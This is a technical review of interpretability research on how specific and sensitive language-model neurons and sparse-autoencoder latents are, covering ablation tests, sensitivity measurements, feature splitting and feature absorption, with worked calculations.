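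The result also doesn't support labels based on a handful of top examples. Over a million tokens, the top 3% of a neuron's activations contains 30,000 activations. Someone who reads the 20 strongest has seen one in 1,500 of the activations in the positive range that Tigges and colleagues found influential. The evidence suggests that activations close to zero matter little, but it doesn't show how well a label fits moderate ones.

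### How well labels predict the activations that matter

In Tigges and colleagues' study, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. In one of several tests of these descriptions, a judge model given only the description predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. However, the comparison passages were random text, which rarely resembles the concept, so a label that is somewhat too broad could still do well. Testing for that requires hard negatives, which are passages that lack the concept but look as though they might have it.

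The base rate matters here too. Suppose that the judge is right about 95% of the passages that activate a neuron and 95% of those that don't. If one passage in a hundred activates the neuron, then only

$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.01}{0.95 \times 0.01 + 0.05 \times 0.99} \approx 16\%$$

of the passages that the judge picks out would really activate it. The judge's errors may not split evenly like this, but 95% accuracy doesn't mean that 95% of its positive predictions are right.

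In another test, which relates more directly to the model's output, the researchers removed a neuron, which damages the model's predictions, and had the judge simulate its activations token by token from the neuron's description. In the high-activation range, the simulated activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A label that named the right topic but the wrong tokens should do badly on this test. This result is therefore more informative than the 95%, although it doesn't cover weak activations.

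The agents could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This shows that the descriptions capture what activates the neurons most strongly. It doesn't test whether the descriptions are specific at weaker activations, because a neuron that responds strongly to violins and weakly to sailing would still pass with the label "violins".

Tigges and colleagues conclude that the model depends more on stronger firings, and that they can describe those firings more precisely. If that holds generally, labels fail mostly on weak firings, which the model depends on little. Labels would then be more reliable for explaining why a model gave a particular answer than their specificity over all firings would suggest.

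### Does this hold for other models?

The ablation result comes from one model. Later that month, inneratom-ai (2026) reported a similar test on 23 open models, with 270 million to 35 billion parameters, in a LessWrong post titled *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*. Six of the models were mixtures of experts and the other 17 were dense models, which run every neuron on every token. inneratom-ai fixed the rise in loss at 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model needed to stay within it, rather than fixing the number of neurons to keep.

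In all four dense families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, for example, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has about 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed on each token still went up a great deal. The same happened in the other families:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
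|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

The falling share supports Goodfire's view that models can do without most of their weak activations, and suggests that this is more true of larger models. The rising number makes it harder to understand a model by reading labels. The largest Gemma 3 model needs 286,000 neurons for a single token, and reading their labels at one per second would take more than three days.

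Some of the increase could come from the way the test works. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so 2.9% of it is a smaller amount, and they have to meet a slightly stricter standard. This seems unlikely to explain most of a twentyfold increase.

A single behaviour may need far fewer neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 100 MLP neurons are enough to control a model's behaviour on a test of subject-verb agreement, and that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as SAE latents do. This is consistent with inneratom-ai's result, because the number of activations that matter depends on what one is trying to explain, and subject-verb agreement is a much narrower task than preserving every prediction on ordinary text.

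#### The shared expert

inneratom-ai also disputes how to count the neurons in Goodfire's model. In addition to the experts that the router chooses, each layer has a shared expert that runs on every token. Tigges and colleagues left it untouched, so the 92.2% refers only to neurons in the chosen experts. Once the shared expert counts, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, not 7.8%. These figures imply that the shared expert has roughly 500 neurons:

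$$\frac{320 + 500}{4{,}096 + 500} \approx 18\%$$

When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, keeping 12% of them was enough to stay within the same rise in loss. This figure is fairer than 7.8% or 18% because it counts all the active neurons and doesn't automatically keep weak ones. The other 88% still weren't needed, so the conclusion is largely unchanged.

#### Neurons that see only some of the text

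Another of inneratom-ai's findings is more about specificity. Neurons in the experts look unusually selective, because their strongest activations fall on only a few distinct tokens, but this holds only for the tokens that the router sends them. If a router sent an expert only medical text, a neuron in that expert could look like a detector for the word "dose" because it never receives the other words that would activate it.

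To test this, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with k-means instead of the router in two mixture-of-experts models. The neurons looked almost as selective as before, so much of their apparent selectivity came from sorting the tokens into groups. This doesn't make the neurons' labels wrong in practice, because the router keeps most other text away from them, but it does mean that some of their specificity comes from the router. inneratom-ai has not run the test on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, so it isn't clear whether the same is true there.

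#### Unusual text

The choice of text could also affect how much weak activations matter. The main concern in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a reply to Goodfire on the same forum, is that people want interpretability to explain and predict behaviour that nobody expected. The post calls for tests on texts such as gibberish, system prompts, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and invented patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt.

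Such texts may cause trouble because a strange prompt, like the adversarial attacks mentioned earlier, could combine concepts that rarely occur together, so that many small amounts of interference add up. A low average loss on ordinary text would not rule this out.

### Do 90% of neurons have one main job?

The importance of weak activations also affects how interpretable neurons in general appear to be. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, by contrast, Jermyn's median neuron in a one-layer model scored zero for interpretability, and an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since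 then, so the figures don't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

Cammarata warns that the 90% depends partly on how weak an activation one counts. In Cammarata's experience, including weaker activations tends to add related things and seldom makes a neuron illegible. For example, the *Titanic* neuron responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, and a neuron for Donald Trump responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people connected with Trump. A broader label would fit these looser versions of the same concept.

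Cammarata found that when the *Titanic* neuron fired on apparently unrelated text, it was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. The tool that flagged these firings as unrelated used only the preceding text, so it missed this pattern. Such errors, like the proxy errors in the DNA latent's density plot, would make a unit look more mixed than it is.

Whether a neuron counts as responding mainly to one concept can also depend on whether the threshold is a fraction of its highest activation or a percentile of all its activations. The invented unit would probably pass if we counted only activations above half its maximum, but not if we counted the top 1%, which includes every time it fires. Cammarata is wary of applying one standard to all neurons and prefers to rely on each neuron's natural range. That is sensible for studying a single neuron, but it makes the percentage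 of neurons that pass, out of thousands, hard for anyone else to reproduce.

Looking only at strong activations, Cammarata estimates from small samples that about 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures. This isn't directly comparable with the 90% that have one main job, because a neuron with two related jobs could count towards the first figure but not the second. Adding the 7% with two related jobs to the 90% also gives 97%, so we can't tell from these figures how much the verdict improves when we ignore weak activations.

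Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons drive a neuron's activation and which later ones use its output, then group its activations into "modes" that play different roles in the computation. Most neurons have either a single mode or one with far more causal effect than the rest. One neuron, for instance, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Defining a neuron's main job by causal effect is reasonable, but it doesn't guarantee high specificity, because many of the neuron's weak activations can still be on something else. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

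### What critics make of the claim

IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026) reports an objection from Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, that Cammarata's claim uses the word "readable" too broadly. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, adds that Nanda found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture of interpretability. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings.

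Hilton's figure and Cammarata's could both be roughly right, because one is about whole models and the other is about single neurons. Someone could have an accurate label for every neuron in a model and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata acknowledges that some people have taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question. If they matter a lot, activations that are negligible individually could be important together, and judging neurons one at a time would miss that.

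A more theoretical argument supports Cammarata. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects language models to pack extra concepts into the residual stream but not into their MLP neurons. Linsefors thinks that doing both would create too much noise and that correcting the errors would probably not be worthwhile. Compression is also much more necessary in the residual stream.

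If Linsefors is right, neurons could still have mixed weak activations, because they read from a residual stream in which concepts overlap. But these activations would mostly be noise from the stream rather than further concepts the model stores there, so removing them should do little damage, which is what Tigges and colleagues found. Their result is not decisive, because a model could also store concepts in combinations of strong activations, which the ablation leaves in place.

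### Judging a neuron by what it adds

The answer so far has depended on the inputs that make a neuron fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, look instead at what a neuron contributes to the model's output. They interpreted neurons' output vectors with a tool called the J-lens, and tested their hypotheses by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

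This is compatible with the many studies in which neurons fire on unrelated inputs. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on a prompt about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The topics have little in common, but the tool is called John the Ripper and the Gospel is John's, and in both cases the neuron adds "John" to the residual stream. The neuron's automated description in Choi and colleagues' collection covers only what activates it and doesn't mention John.

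This is possible because the neuron can add only a multiple of one fixed vector, whatever causes it to fire. Unrelated inputs at the same pole must therefore lead to the same kind of output. The John neuron's activation is negative for both prompts, so it adds its vector with the sign reversed both times. A neuron could contribute two unrelated concepts at once, such as "John" and "Seattle", only if its vector carried both. Shone and Dunlap's figure suggests that such vectors are rare.

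A neuron that looks bad on specificity can do well on their measure. If the John neuron is labelled "password cracking", every firing on a Gospel counts as an error, but if the label is "the next word is likely to be John", its firings on both topics are correct. Labelling the *Titanic* neuron by the likely next word also makes its firings before "boat" correct.

But a low rate of mixed outputs doesn't imply high specificity, even with the better label. Suppose the John neuron also fired weakly on recipes and tax law. Each time, it would add a little "John" where the concept is irrelevant. Shone and Dunlap's measure would not count these firings as mixed, because the neuron would still contribute only one concept. Even a neuron that fired at random would score well on this measure if its vector carried a single concept. The 1% figure therefore means that a neuron's effect usually has one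 meaning, but it doesn't measure how often that effect is appropriate.

Shone and Dunlap also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. This gives the argument from effect size some support in deep models, because strong and weak activations could have quite different effects if later layers reinterpreted the output. With a stable meaning, a weak activation is more likely to have the same kind of effect as a strong one, but smaller. The finding doesn't show that the effect is proportional to the activation, since a contribution below a later neuron's threshold can still have no effect on that neuron.

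Their results on facts show that making a model get a fact wrong usually takes changes to many neurons, although these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact. An individual neuron's contribution can thus be easy to interpret but too small to matter except in combination with others. One would need to know how strongly these neurons fire to tell whether weak activations play a large part in recalling facts.

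Weak activations can matter to someone who uses a neuron as a detector, even if they have no effect on the model. In their second post, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons to detect harmful text. These generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, though usually not as well as classifiers trained on labeled examples. If the detector's activation threshold is low, it may flag harmless text that activates the neuron weakly, but if the threshold is high, it will miss harmful text that activates the neuron weakly.

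## How often does a unit fire when its concept is present?

If a unit used to detect harmful text does not activate at all on much of that text, lowering the threshold will not catch those cases. To measure how often a unit misses its concept, researchers have to select texts that contain the concept without using the unit's activations. Otherwise, they will overestimate its sensitivity.

A researcher can estimate the specificity of the invented unit from earlier sections by reading 100 of its firings. To estimate its sensitivity from 100 occurrences of the concept, they would have to search about 100,000 tokens of random text, because only one token in a thousand contains the concept. Even then, the estimate would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

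Researchers have found three ways to get such texts more cheaply:

| Source of the texts | Advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real text, searched by a language model | The concept appears in its natural variety | Rare concepts yield few texts, and the model's mistakes can count against the unit |
| New text, written by a language model | It is cheap enough to test thousands of units | The new texts may differ from real ones in ways that affect the unit |
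| Datasets that people have already labeled | The labels don't depend on the unit | They cover only concepts that someone chose to label |

### Searching real text

Templeton and colleagues had graded the firings of four Claude 3 Sonnet latents. In July 2024, Nicholas Turner, Adam Jermyn and Joshua Batson at Anthropic searched real text for those latents' concepts. They gave Claude a passage and a phrase naming the concept, and asked it to rate from 0 to 10 how relevant the concept was to the passage. Before rating, Claude had to reason about how often the passage mentioned the concept and how central the concept was to the passage's meaning. The researchers preferred this to having Claude write examples, because Claude only had to recognise the concept rather than reproduce all of its uses in realistic proportions.

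Turner and colleagues first compared several versions of Claude on passages where a latent was active. The ratings agreed closely, and the researchers' own checks were reassuring. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then rated 160,000 passages of 128 tokens for each concept. This sample of about 20 million tokens had too few passages about the Golden Gate Bridge to analyse, so they analysed only the latents for brain sciences, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions. They counted a latent as detecting the concept in a passage if it fired on any token.

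All three latents did not fire on most of the passages that contained their concepts, including passages that Claude rated as highly relevant. Claude gave a 10 to a passage about molecules that stop nerve fibres from growing through a scar, but the brain sciences latent did not fire anywhere in it. The transit latent did not fire on a discussion of ring roads and tunnel-building, nor did the tourist attraction latent fire on a passage about Angkor Wat, both of which Claude rated 9. Yet these latents' strong activations had matched their labels closely. A strong activation can therefore be a reliable sign of a concept even if the latent usually fails to fire when the concept is present.

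Some misses may come from the wording of the label. For the tourist attraction latent, Claude looked for "Monuments and popular tourist destinations", but the Angkor Wat passage is mostly about the temple's symbolism and an invasion in 1177, so a latent that responds to tourism would probably not fire on it. Wording is a less likely explanation for the miss on the nerve fibre passage, because almost any definition of brain science would include that passage.

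Claude's mistakes could also lower the measured sensitivity. Suppose that 160 of the 160,000 passages contain the concept, and that Claude gives a high rating to 90% of these and to 0.1% of the others. It would then select 144 passages with the concept and about 160 without it. A perfect unit would fire on only the 144, so its measured sensitivity would be 47%. Comparing versions of Claude on passages where a latent fires can't rule this out, because the concept is usually present in those passages. But the researchers spot-checked passages that Claude had rated highly relevant and agreed with the ratings, which makes such a large error unlikely.

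Turner and colleagues then counted how many of the passages rated 9 or 10 activated each latent in the SAEs. The three latents ranked in the top 0.1% to 10%, well below the most sensitive ones. A latent that responds to the history of tourist attractions fired in every highly rated tourism passage. For brain sciences, the most sensitive latent seemed to respond to descriptions of experiments on human subjects, whether or not they involved the brain. The most sensitive latent for transit infrastructure had no clear interpretation.

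High sensitivity is less impressive when the test allows a firing anywhere in a passage. A latent that fired at random on 1% of all tokens would fire at least once in

$$1 - 0.99^{128} \approx 72\%$$

of the passages, whatever they were about. The ranking therefore favours latents that fire often, and a fair comparison would also include how often each latent fires in passages without the concept.

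### Writing new text

Tian and colleagues wanted a test that they could run on thousands of latents, so they had a language model write the texts. For each latent, they follow three steps:

1. They run 2 million tokens of text through the model and collect 15 excerpts that activate the latent. Ten are the strongest examples. The other five are a random draw that favours stronger activations. Each excerpt consists of the activating token and the ten tokens on either side.
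2. They mark the activating tokens and show the excerpts to GPT-4.1-mini, which writes ten new texts. Its instructions are to keep whatever all the excerpts have in common and to vary the texts only in the ways that the excerpts vary.
3. They run the new texts through the model. The latent's sensitivity is the share of them that activate it.

For example, the texts for a latent that fires on the word "watermelon" mention watermelon in connection with sorbet, pregnancy cravings and eating contests. If seven of ten new texts activate the latent, its sensitivity is 0.7.

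GPT-4.1-mini never receives a label. Earlier studies usually used a label to generate or search for texts, so a low score could mean either that the unit failed to fire on its concept or that the label was wrong. When Tian and colleagues added automatically written labels to the instructions, the new texts activated the latents less often. They think this is because such labels can be too general and imprecise.

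Their most detailed results are for an SAE with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. They sampled 10,000 latents, and 2,061 met the conditions for the test. Most of these were highly sensitive. Among the 2,061 tested, 1,347 had an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, which means that a language model could use a label to predict well where they fire. Of these interpretable latents, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, including 23 at 0.2 or less.

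The 82 are about 6% of the interpretable latents, and some may have scored low by chance. If a latent fires on 80% of suitable texts, it has a 3.3% chance of scoring 0.5 or less on a sample of ten. Its chance of scoring 0.2 or less is under one in 10,000, so sampling chance can't account for the 23. However, all ten texts for a latent come from a single request, so if GPT-4.1-mini misidentified what the excerpts had in common, all ten could fail.

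The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24. One reason could be that tests of whether a label predicts a unit's firing contain few cases that would reveal low sensitivity. For example, Tigges and colleagues used random text as their comparison passages. Random text rarely contains the concept, so a neuron that failed to fire on nine in ten occurrences of its concept could still do well. Their agents also succeeded in writing text that strongly activates a neuron, which shows that the neuron can fire on its concept but not how often it does.

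### Checking the failures

A low sensitivity score is only meaningful if the texts that failed to activate the latent resemble those that did activate it. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed human raters several real excerpts for a latent and one other text, without revealing where the other text came from. The raters rated it as indistinguishable from the excerpts, closely related, weakly related or unrelated. All the latents in this check had interpretability scores of at least 0.9.

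| Further text | Number | Rated indistinguishable |
|---|---|---|
| New text that failed to activate the latent | 62 | 79% |
| Another real excerpt for the latent | 24 | 83% |
| New text written for a different latent | 16 | 0% |

Only one of the 62 failed texts was rated unrelated. The check had just 24 real excerpts for comparison, so it can't rule out a true gap of 20 points between the top two rows. But it shows that people can't tell most of the failed texts apart from the latent's real examples, so GPT-4.1-mini's misunderstandings are not the main cause of the failures.

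A latent may still depend on a detail that neither the raters nor GPT-4.1-mini noticed, such as a particular preceding word. It will then miss some texts that fit its label, which matters to anyone who relies on the label, even if one could call the latent perfectly sensitive to a narrower concept.

Some of the lowest scores are probably artefacts. About 30% of the new texts have five or fewer tokens before the one that should activate the latent, and these texts fail to activate it more often than the others do. Eight interpretable latents had a sensitivity of exactly zero. For three of them, the new texts tended to begin with the words that should have activated the latent, so the model had no earlier context.

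Copying would cause the opposite error, because a text that repeats a real excerpt is an easy test. The researchers found little copying. A new text and a real excerpt shared at least five consecutive tokens in 3.1% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for two real excerpts.

### Which latents the test leaves out

Two filters limit how well these scores represent an SAE as a whole. The first removes latents with fewer than 15 excerpts in 2 million tokens, so a latent that fires less than about once in 130,000 tokens is usually too rare to test. Many latents for specific people or places could be this rare.

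The other filter removes latents that depend on longer context. Many latents stop firing on their own examples when these are cut to short excerpts. Tian and colleagues keep a latent only if at least 90% of its excerpts still activate it. Without this rule, a latent could fail to fire on a new text merely because the text was too short. But the rule excludes many latents, especially in wide SAEs. In Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, it removed 51% of the latents Tian and colleagues examined at a width of 65,000 and 79% at a width of a million.

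The filter also raises the scores substantially. Across 112 smaller SAEs from the SAEBench benchmark, the researchers report an average sensitivity of 0.83 before filtering and 0.98 after. The high averages therefore describe latents that need only a few words of context. The filter might exclude a latent for sarcasm or for a contradiction between two paragraphs.

Another limitation is that any activation above zero counts as firing. A latent that reaches 8 on its real examples but only 0.5 on every new text would have a sensitivity of 1. If weak activations also occur on texts without the concept, an activation of 0.5 would be poor evidence for it, and the perfect score would be of little use to anyone using the latent as a detector. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that they make little use of activation strength.

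The choice of excerpts also biases the test toward the top of the activation range. Ten of the 15 are the latent's strongest examples, and the other five are also skewed toward strong activations. If a latent responds strongly to violins and weakly to sailing, GPT-4.1-mini would mostly be given excerpts about violins and would write about violins. The test would give a fair estimate of the latent's sensitivity to violins, but almost no information about its sensitivity to sailing.

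### Wider SAEs and SAEs with more active latents

Tian and colleagues repeated the test on 29 Gemma Scope SAEs with between 65,000 and a million latents. Average sensitivity fell from between 0.92 and 0.94 at the smallest width to between 0.85 and 0.87 at the largest. Adjusting for how often latents fire did not change this trend. Sensitivity also fell with width, though much less, in seven types of SAE from SAEBench, including Matryoshka SAEs, which researchers designed to avoid some of the problems of large SAEs. After filtering, the SAEBench averages for Gemma 2 2B are 0.984 at a width of 4,000 and about 0.981 at 65,000.

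The filter may hide part of the decline. It removes latents that fail on their own shortened examples, and it removes more from wide SAEs, so wide SAEs may lose more of their least reliable latents before the comparison. A likely cause of the decline is that a wide SAE divides concepts among more latents.

At a fixed width, sensitivity rises with L0, the average number of latents active on one input. The paper uses "sparsity" to mean L0, so its statement that sensitivity increases with sparsity refers to having more active latents, which most people would call less sparse.

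An SAE with a high L0 could be more sensitive simply because its latents fire more readily, but then their specificity should fall. This is hard to test in a language model because nobody has a complete list of the model's concepts. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoided this problem by training SAEs on artificial activations. They built these by adding known directions, one for each of 16,384 concepts, in a 768-dimensional space. Some concepts tend to occur together, and others form hierarchies, so that "golden retriever" can be present only if "dog" is. The researchers know which concepts are present in every input, so they can calculate specificity and sensitivity directly.

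In one experiment, SAEs with 4,096 latents were trained at L0 values from 15 to 45, and each latent was compared with the concept whose direction it matched best. As L0 rose, the latents gained sensitivity and lost specificity, as they would if their firing thresholds were lowered. The best SAEs reached an F1 of about 0.88, which would mean missing about one occurrence in eight if specificity and sensitivity were equal. Simple classifiers trained on the true labels did much better on the 4,096 most common concepts, with an average specificity of 0.98 and sensitivity of 0.97. The activations therefore contained the information needed to detect these concepts, but the SAEs' latents did not capture all of it.

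Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also found that F1 fell for every type of SAE when they varied each concept's strength more. They attribute this to weak occurrences being hard to tell apart from interference. The benchmark assumes that every concept is a direction, which may be too simple for real models, so its numbers are probably closer to a best case than to what a language model would give.

#### A test with the opposite result

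*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* reports that a higher L0 makes some latents less likely to stay active when a text is paraphrased. The SAEs are of the TopK type, which keeps only the $k$ highest-scoring latents on each input, so $k$ sets an upper limit on L0. The researchers trained SAEs on GPT-2 with every combination of three widths and three values of $k$, and repeated each combination three times. For latents that fire on between 0.5% and 5% of inputs, which the paper calls rare, average sensitivity changed as follows:

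| Setting | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ = 32, 64, 128 | 0.645 | 0.591 | 0.497 |
| Width = 3,072, 6,144, 12,288 | 0.575 | 0.589 | 0.570 |

Sensitivity fell by 15 points as $k$ rose but hardly changed with width. Tian and colleagues instead found that sensitivity rose with L0 and fell with width.

The disagreement over L0 may arise because the two tests start from different firings. The paraphrase test starts from any text on which a latent is active, however weakly. Raising $k$ adds more latents with scores just above the cutoff, and a slight rewording can push them below it. In the widest SAE with the highest $k$, 94.1% of the firings closest to the cutoff disappeared in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Tian and colleagues' test starts mainly from the strongest examples. A higher L0 adds few weak firings to that set but makes it easier for new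 texts to activate the latent. More active latents could therefore improve sensitivity to clear cases of a concept while adding weak firings that disappear when the text is reworded.

Other differences between the studies could contribute. The paraphrase test averages the model's activations over a whole text before applying the SAE, while Tian and colleagues look at individual tokens. Its "rare" latents are also hundreds of times more common than the rarest ones in Tian and colleagues' sample. The two studies may disagree less about the effect of width than they appear to, because the GPT-2 experiment covers a small range of widths. In the same paper's experiment on a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, with $k$ fixed at 64, sensitivity fell from 0.672 for an SAE with 16,384 latents to 0.647 for one with 65,536.

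Absolute scores are even harder to compare across studies. With one set of GPT-2 SAEs, the rare latents had an average sensitivity of 0.585 on one collection of paraphrases and 0.467 on another. Only the texts changed, yet the 12-point drop is larger than the difference between the narrowest and widest SAEs in Gemma Scope.

### Datasets with existing labels

The third source of texts is data that people have sorted by concept, such as product reviews marked as positive or negative. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses four such datasets. For each concept, it picks the latent whose average activation differs most between training texts with and without the concept. It then fits a simple classifier to that latent's activation and measures the classifier's accuracy on new texts.

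This test starts with a concept and finds the latent that detects it best, whereas the methods above start with a latent and measure how often it fires when its concept is present. A good result shows that the SAE has a useful latent for the concept, but most of the SAE's latents could still have poor sensitivity.

Accuracy also combines two kinds of error, missed instances and false alarms. If half the texts contain the concept, a classifier with 80% accuracy could catch every instance but raise a false alarm on 40% of the other texts, or it could catch only 60% of the instances and raise no false alarms. Reporting sensitivity therefore requires counting the two kinds of error separately.

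Labeled data can also show when a concept is too broad for one latent. *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* compares two ways of combining several SAEs, and one outperforms the other once the classifier can use two or more latents per concept. The paper suggests that this method works best when a concept corresponds to several latents, because specific latents can together detect a more general concept.

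#### Single neurons as detectors of harmful text

Shone and Dunlap tested neurons as zero-shot detectors, using no labeled examples to train the detector or choose the neurons. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search selected neurons in open models based on their top passages, their automated descriptions and the J-lens readings of what they add to the output.

These neurons generally did better than keyword search, which suggests that they respond to more than a few telltale words. Where they did worse than trained classifiers, they may have missed harmful texts (low sensitivity) or flagged harmless ones (low specificity). Choosing neurons by their top passages makes misses a particular risk, because two neurons can have equally convincing top passages but very different sensitivities.

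"Harmful text" is also a very broad concept for one neuron. If it consisted of ten equally common kinds, including text about malware, a neuron that fired on every malware text and nothing else would have a sensitivity of only 10%. Ten neurons, one for each kind, could together detect all harmful text, but their false alarms would add up. If each fired on 1% of harmless texts, independently of the others, at least one would fire on nearly 10% of them.

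## Why does a unit miss some instances of its concept?

A unit can miss an instance of its concept because another unit fires instead, the concept appears in an unfamiliar form, or the unit's response falls just short of the firing threshold. In other cases, the unit responds consistently to something narrower than its label. The first cause, as described here, results from how SAEs learn, so it affects SAE latents rather than neurons.

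### Feature splitting

Feature splitting occurs when a wider SAE has several specific latents where a narrower one had a single general latent. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima et al., 2025) gives the example of a punctuation latent that splits into latents for full stops, commas and question marks. Like the malware neuron in the earlier example, the comma latent has limited sensitivity for punctuation as a whole, even if it fires reliably on commas.

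Splits are usually easy to recognise because the difference between the latents is easy to describe. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that an SAE for the language model Gemma-2-2B had one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another for tokens starting with an uppercase "L". To detect such splits automatically, they train a classifier on the best latent for a concept, then on the best two, and so on. They count an added latent as part of a split if it raises the F1 score by more than 0.03. For the letter L, the second latent raised the score by about 0.08, and each later one raised it by less than 0.01.

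An SAE can also merge independent concepts, which Bussmann and colleagues call feature composition. For example, a single "red triangle" latent can replace separate "red" and "triangle" latents, so that one latent is active instead of two. A latent labeled "red" may then miss red triangles.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, the general latent remains but stops firing on cases that a more specific latent covers. Bussmann and colleagues found an example in a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fires on female words such as "she", "girl", "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fires on "Lily" or "Sue", which have their own latents. It still fires only on female words, so its specificity is no lower and its top examples don't show that it misses some.

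Absorption follows from the training objective. Let $p$ be the direction for a general concept, such as "starts with S", and $c$ the direction for a specific one, such as the word "short". Both have length 1 and they are orthogonal. The specific concept never occurs without the general one, so the model's activation is $p + c$ on "short" and $p$ on other words starting with S. An SAE with two latents can rebuild $p + c$ exactly in two ways:

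| Solution | General latent | Specific latent | Total activation (L1 cost) | Active latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | 1, along $p$ | 1, along $c$ | 2 | 2 |
| Absorbed | 0 | $\sqrt{2}$, along $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$ | 1.41 | 1 |

On other words starting with S, both solutions use only the general latent, at a cost of 1. The absorbed solution is therefore never worse and is cheaper whenever "short" occurs. To stay silent on "short", the general latent only has to read the direction $p - c$ instead of $p$:

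$$(p - c)\cdot p = 1, \qquad (p - c)\cdot(p + c) = 1 - 1 = 0$$

Training can reach this solution gradually. Suppose the general latent reads $p - \delta c$ and the specific latent writes along $c + \delta p$, scaled to length 1. The reconstruction is perfect for every $\delta$ between 0 and 1, and the cost on $p + c$ is

$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

This falls steadily from 2 to 1.41 as $\delta$ rises, so every small step towards absorption reduces the loss. Chanin and colleagues prove a version in which the directions can have any length and the L1 penalty falls from 2 to 1. Fixing the length at 1 gives a fairer comparison, because otherwise an SAE could reduce its L1 penalty just by lengthening its directions and shrinking its activations.

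Absorption also appeared in SAEs trained on four artificial concepts. The SAE learned one latent for each concept when the concepts occurred independently, but when one concept occurred only alongside a more general one, the general concept's latent stopped firing whenever the specific concept was present. SAEs that limit the number of active latents instead of penalising total activation showed the same pattern, since absorption frees a place for another latent.

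Under more realistic conditions, absorption can be partial. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general concept vary, its latent activated at 1.00 when the concept occurred alone, but at only 0.22 when the specific concept was also present. If the general concept was weaker, at 0.75, the latent did not fire at all. A weak activation can therefore come from a clear instance of the concept.

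General latents can also replace specific ones. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, consider a text in which $k$ related concepts are present at once, such as apples, bananas and pears. Let $\lambda$ be the cost of each active latent and $\alpha$ the size of what distinguishes each fruit from the shared "fruit" direction. Separate latents cost $\lambda k$, while a single fruit latent costs $\lambda$ plus a reconstruction error of $\alpha^2 k$. The fruit latent is cheaper when

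$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k-1}$$

This never happens with one fruit, and the threshold gets lower with more fruits. Zhang and colleagues call this absorption too, although here the specific latents are the ones that don't fire. Their evidence from real SAEs is about the directions of latents rather than which ones fire, so it's less clear how many misses this causes.

### Testing absorption with first letters

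To test whether absorption happens in real language models, Chanin and colleagues used the first letter of a token as the concept, because they could check it with certainty. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with a few words and their first letters, then asked for the first letter of another word, which the model usually gets right.

They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify each letter from the model's activations on the word. They then looked for the latent closest to each probe's direction in Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents. No SAE matched the probes. SAEs with a higher L0 tended to have more sensitive but less specific letter latents, as in the artificial data described earlier.

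Latent 6510 in an SAE for layer 3 seems to detect words starting with S and has an F1 score of 0.81. It fires on many such words but not on " short", where latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Latent 1085 has only about a fifth of latent 6510's alignment with the S probe, but its activation is about five times as strong, so it adds a similar amount of the "starts with S" signal.

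To check whether the model uses this contribution, they measured the score of the correct letter minus the average score of the other letters. Switching off latent 1085 reduced this difference by more than 6, while switching off any other latent changed it by less than 0.5. After they removed the S direction from latent 1085, switching off the latent no longer had a significant effect. The model therefore still uses the information that "short" starts with S, but gets it through a latent that most people would label "short".

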